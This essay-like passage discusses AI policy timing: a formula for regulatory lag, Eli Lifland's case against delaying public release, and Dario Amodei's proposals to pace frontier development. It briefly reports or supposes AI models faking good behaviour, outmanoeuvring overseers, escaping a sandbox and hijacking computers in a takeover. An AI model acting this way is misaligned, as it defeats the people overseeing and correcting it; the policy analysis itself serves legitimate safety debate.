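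Workplaces adopted chatbots quickly but changed less. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found essentially no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This may mean that firms were slow to reorganise, or that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 weren't useful enough to justify reorganising. Regulators' response times varied most, from days for the bans on DeepSeek to 32 months for the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

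In a simple model of such delays, an institution studies the best public AI, takes A months to adopt rules that suit it, and then starts again. The rules are A months behind AI when they take effect and 2A months behind when they are replaced. If capability doubles every d months, the ratio of AI's capability to the level the rules were written for grows over that period from 2^(A/d) to 2^(2A/d).

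| Time to adjust | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 to 2.8 times | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 to 64 times | 2.8 to 8 times |
| 24 months | 64 to 4,096 times | 8 to 64 times |

The formula doesn't include the release interval, so for an institution that takes a year to adjust, it hardly matters whether the public model improves in two large steps or ten small ones. Only faster adjustment or slower progress helps. The table exaggerates the practical problem, because good rules don't become useless whenever AI improves, and doubling the time horizon doesn't double AI's effect on a school.

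OpenAI partly accepted this in 2025. It expected society to have time to adapt if AI behaved like earlier technologies. But if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, OpenAI didn't expect "typical regulation to be able to do much either", and thought companies would need to work directly with several governments.

### Lifland's argument against delaying release alone

In AI Futures Notes, Eli Lifland argues that checking a model before public release may be too late. In his simplified account, a developer's staff use a new AI internally to build a more capable successor, which the developer then releases. A takeover, by the AI or by a small group controlling it, might happen only after that release, but the earlier AI would already have shaped the successor's goals.

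He doubts that a final safety check would stop such a successor. It might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Even if people suspected a problem, competition and the model's usefulness would push the company to release it.

Delaying a release would also leave outsiders with fewer tools for safety research and less power relative to the developer. Lifland thinks a limited release to chosen partners misses most of the benefits of a public one, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. He also thinks companies should publicly release models that are nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research, which reverses the usual order.

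The earlier formula shows why he objects to delay only when development continues at full speed. With a three-month lag and a four-month doubling time, internal capability is 1.7 times public capability just after a release. Adding three months to the lag raises the ratio to 2.8. If the company also halves its speed of development, so that capability doubles every eight months, the ratio stays at 1.7.

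Lifland therefore worries about laws that many safety advocates support. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose requirements on models before public release, and liability for harm would also encourage companies to delay releases. He thinks such measures may do more harm than good, though he is far from confident.

He accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse, but only for weeks or months. Over one to five years he finds the effect unclear, because defenders also learn from public models. Over longer periods he thinks delay is probably harmful, since the greatest threats may come from technologies that don't exist yet, and society's general readiness would matter more against them than any particular defence. He also accepts that delaying release could be a useful first step towards slowing development, if its supporters say openly that this is their aim.

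This argument is weakest in assuming that people would use earlier access well. Lifland supports that assumption partly with *AI 2027*, in which secrecy contributes to a failure to act, but a scenario illustrates an argument and isn't evidence for it. His case about goals is stronger because it doesn't depend on public opinion. If internal AI shapes its successors, a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover the most important stage.

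### The case against quick release

As Lifland himself acknowledges, public models help rivals. That help speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead, which makes it harder for the leader to slow down. Quick releases may therefore shorten the time society has to adapt.

Release also makes customers part of an experiment, and the millions who talked to the flattering GPT-4o had not volunteered to find its faults. Amodei took this concern further in June 2026, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed it. Two days after that report, the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

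The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from deployment also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. A company that earns revenue from releases has a reason to believe that releases are good for safety. But commercial motives can also favour withholding models, to keep methods from rivals. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when the model didn't behave reliably. The commercial motive is a reason to demand better evidence for the policy, and the GPT-4o case shows that this evidence is mixed.

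According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which is the arrangement Lifland most fears.

### Slowing improvement instead of release

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei shifted his focus from release to how fast AI improves. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

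| Approach | What it changes | Effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative deployment | How often the public frontier moves, and by how much | Narrows the gap if it also shortens the release lag |
| Delaying release | How long the public waits for each model | Widens it |
| Pacing | How fast internal models improve | Narrows it if the release lag stays the same |

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, rather than halting training. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

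His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because nobody could trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

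### What has happened since September

The embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. There has been less progress on international agreement. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. The two governments did agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

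Some slowing had begun before the essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

On 30 November, hours before OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes federal legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, two stages that most current rules cover only weakly.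 Amodei would leave these decisions to law, whereas OpenAI wants the companies to agree on standards.

Under the speed limit, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and reassigned staff to security and monitoring.

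Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal version, add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version could therefore provide something close to the extra year that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

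The rest is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 still came out in the autumn. It accepts that the company delayed something, because its share prospectus disclosed a delay in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Smaller-scale research also continued, which offsets part of the delay.

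By Lifland's standard, Anthropic's measures have opposing effects. Delaying pretraining and internal use should narrow the gap between what the company has and what the public can use, but delaying general release widens it. The release delay lasts until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse, so outsiders can't yet tell which effect will be larger.
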